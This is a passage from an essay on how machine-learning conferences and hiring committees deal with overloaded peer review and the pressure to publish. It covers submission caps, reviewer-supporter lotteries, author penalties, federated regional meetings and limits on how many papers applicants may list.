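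In September 2026 it went further and capped the number of papers it would review. Since October, a submission has been guaranteed a review only if a qualified person agrees to serve as a reviewer or area chair on its behalf. That person can support at most two submissions and must vouch that each is ready for a leading conference. Papers without a supporter enter a lottery for any remaining capacity. ACL also limited each author to 20 papers per round, including at most five as first or joint first author.

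A newcomer's chances in the lottery depend on how much the supporters review. Suppose a round is like May 2026, with 17,087 submissions, of which 38% have no supporter, and every paper needs three reviews.

| Reviews written for each supported paper | Reviews left for the lottery | Share of unsupported papers reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 10,594 | 54% |
| 5 | 21,188 | 100% |

*An illustration that assumes there are enough area chairs and no other volunteers.*

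ACL can ask for at most five reviews for each paper a reviewer supports, since a reviewer who supports two papers writes at most ten. The rule can protect reviewers from overload, but some newcomers may have to wait for a later round through no fault of their own. ACL Rolling Review also tries to reduce repeat submissions. Papers with a very low score must skip a round, and those with the lowest score cannot be resubmitted.

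Authors who have to review may do it badly. ICML and ACL Rolling Review can both reject the papers of people who neglect their reviewing duties, but a missing review is easier to prove than a careless one. ICML also offered free registration to the top 25% of reviewers.

### Objections to limits and duties

Chen and colleagues call limits on submissions "an administrative patch on a cultural wound". They argue that limits shift the pressure to publish without reducing it, because researchers have to be more strategic but are no less stressed. ICLR's chairs argue that most authors would suffer more from an overloaded review system than from the new rules, but do not claim to have reduced the pressure to publish.

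The objection is right that a limit of 20 does nothing for a student with two papers who thinks a third would secure a place. A much lower limit could help. If no venue accepted more than two papers from anyone, none of the 200 applicants in the earlier example could start a race by doubling their output. For this to work, all the venues that evaluators care about would have to count papers toward a shared limit. Applicants might still compete in other ways, such as through internships.

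Chen and colleagues also warn that limits hurt junior researchers, who need to build up a publication record. Few students have 20 papers, so the limit harms them mostly when their supervisors have reached it. ICLR's rule for newcomers affects junior researchers more directly. The chairs admit it may hold back young researchers with several good papers that earlier reviewers rejected unfairly, as well as established scientists from other fields. But they expect first-time authors to benefit overall because each paper has a better chance of a fair review.

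The risk of gift authorship depends on the rule. ICLR's chairs acknowledge that their limit for newcomers encourages it, but they watch for it and trust senior researchers to refuse. At ACL Rolling Review, the qualified reviewer does not have to be an author, so newcomers have much less reason to offer authorship. But they still have to know someone willing to write up to five reviews on their behalf.

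ICML has made co-authorship riskier. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues), the program chairs warn that they may reject every paper by every author of a submission that abuses the review system, even if a group leader knew nothing about the abuse. Abuse includes low-quality AI-generated papers and "thinly sliced" work, meaning many papers with small variations on the same theme. Authors must also cite and discuss their own related submissions and give reviewers copies, so that reviewers can spot the slicing.

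If each paper had a 1% chance of triggering this penalty, someone on two papers would have a 2% chance of losing them all, while someone on 20 would have an 18% chance. This gives researchers a good reason to join only papers they have checked. But a careful student may lose a sound paper because their supervisor also co-authored someone else's bad one.

### Year-round reviewing and regional meetings

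Chen and colleagues want to replace the large annual conference with a "community-federated" one. Authors would submit papers to a single global platform at any time of year, and reviewers would assess them without a common deadline. Authors would then present accepted papers at a regional meeting of their choice. Live-streamed talks, online posters and discussion channels would connect the meetings.

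The plan describes regional meetings of 500 to 1,500 people in one passage and 50 to 200 in another. Accommodating the 13,307 people who attended NeurIPS 2024 would take 9 to 27 of the larger meetings or 67 to 267 of the smaller ones. Either size would reduce long flights and help researchers who cannot get a visa. But a student at a meeting of 100 people is less likely to meet a future employer from another continent.

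Reviewing all year would spread the work more evenly and give authors less reason to rush, but would not reduce the number of reviews each paper needs. TMLR accepts papers at any time and still had to introduce quotas. ACL Rolling Review, like the plan, separates reviewing from the conferences, but submissions still bunched up in May 2026. Its organisers asked authors to choose less busy rounds, but authors who want to present at a particular conference have to meet that conference's timetable.

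A central platform could also save work by sending revised papers back to their original reviewers with a list of changes, as ACL Rolling Review does where possible, so that reviewers do not have to start again. Separating publication from attendance would also remove limited venue space as a reason to reject good papers. ICML took a step towards this in 2026, when it began letting authors publish accepted papers in the proceedings without travelling to the conference.

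### Judging researchers on a few papers

None of these measures changes how much employers reward a long publication list. Employers can reduce that reward by asking candidates for a few papers of their choice and ignoring the rest. The German Research Foundation, Germany's main public research funder, decided in 2010 that grant applicants could list only five publications in their CVs. In Britain's 2014 national research assessment, universities could submit at most four pieces of work for most researchers. Professors in the "slow research" initiative had a similar aim when they promised not to screen doctoral applicants by number of papers.

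Such a rule weakens the incentive to write more papers but does not remove it, because a person with more papers has more good ones to choose from. Suppose that each paper's quality is a random score between 0 and 100, and that a committee averages a candidate's best three. The expected average is

100 × (*n* − 1) / (*n* + 1)

for a candidate with *n* papers. It is 71 with six papers and 85 with 12. But if doubling the number of papers left less time for each, and lowered every score by a fifth, the average with 12 would be only 68. The candidate would do better to stop at six. A committee that counted papers would still prefer 12.

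If committees read the papers, they would also depend less on the luck in conference decisions that the NeurIPS experiments revealed. Researchers who submit more papers have more chances to be lucky, and committees that count acceptances reward them for it.

The main obstacle to reading applicants' papers is time. If a committee has 200 applicants with three papers each and spends an hour on every paper, it needs 600 hours. Most committees would first cut the pool to perhaps 20 people, which reduces the reading to 60 hours. If they make that cut by counting papers, students will have as much reason as before to publish early and often. To change that, committees would have to limit the number of papers applicants can list on the application form, so that nobody sees a full publication list at the first screening.

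The effect of limiting how many papers applicants can list is hard to measure, because a researcher who applies to a funder with a five-paper limit usually also applies for jobs where every paper counts. A university with many AI departments could test the effect by introducing the limit in some of them first and comparing how many papers doctoral students submit in departments with and without it. The test would work best if local employers and other universities adopted the same limit, since students will keep writing extra papers if the next place they apply to may count them.
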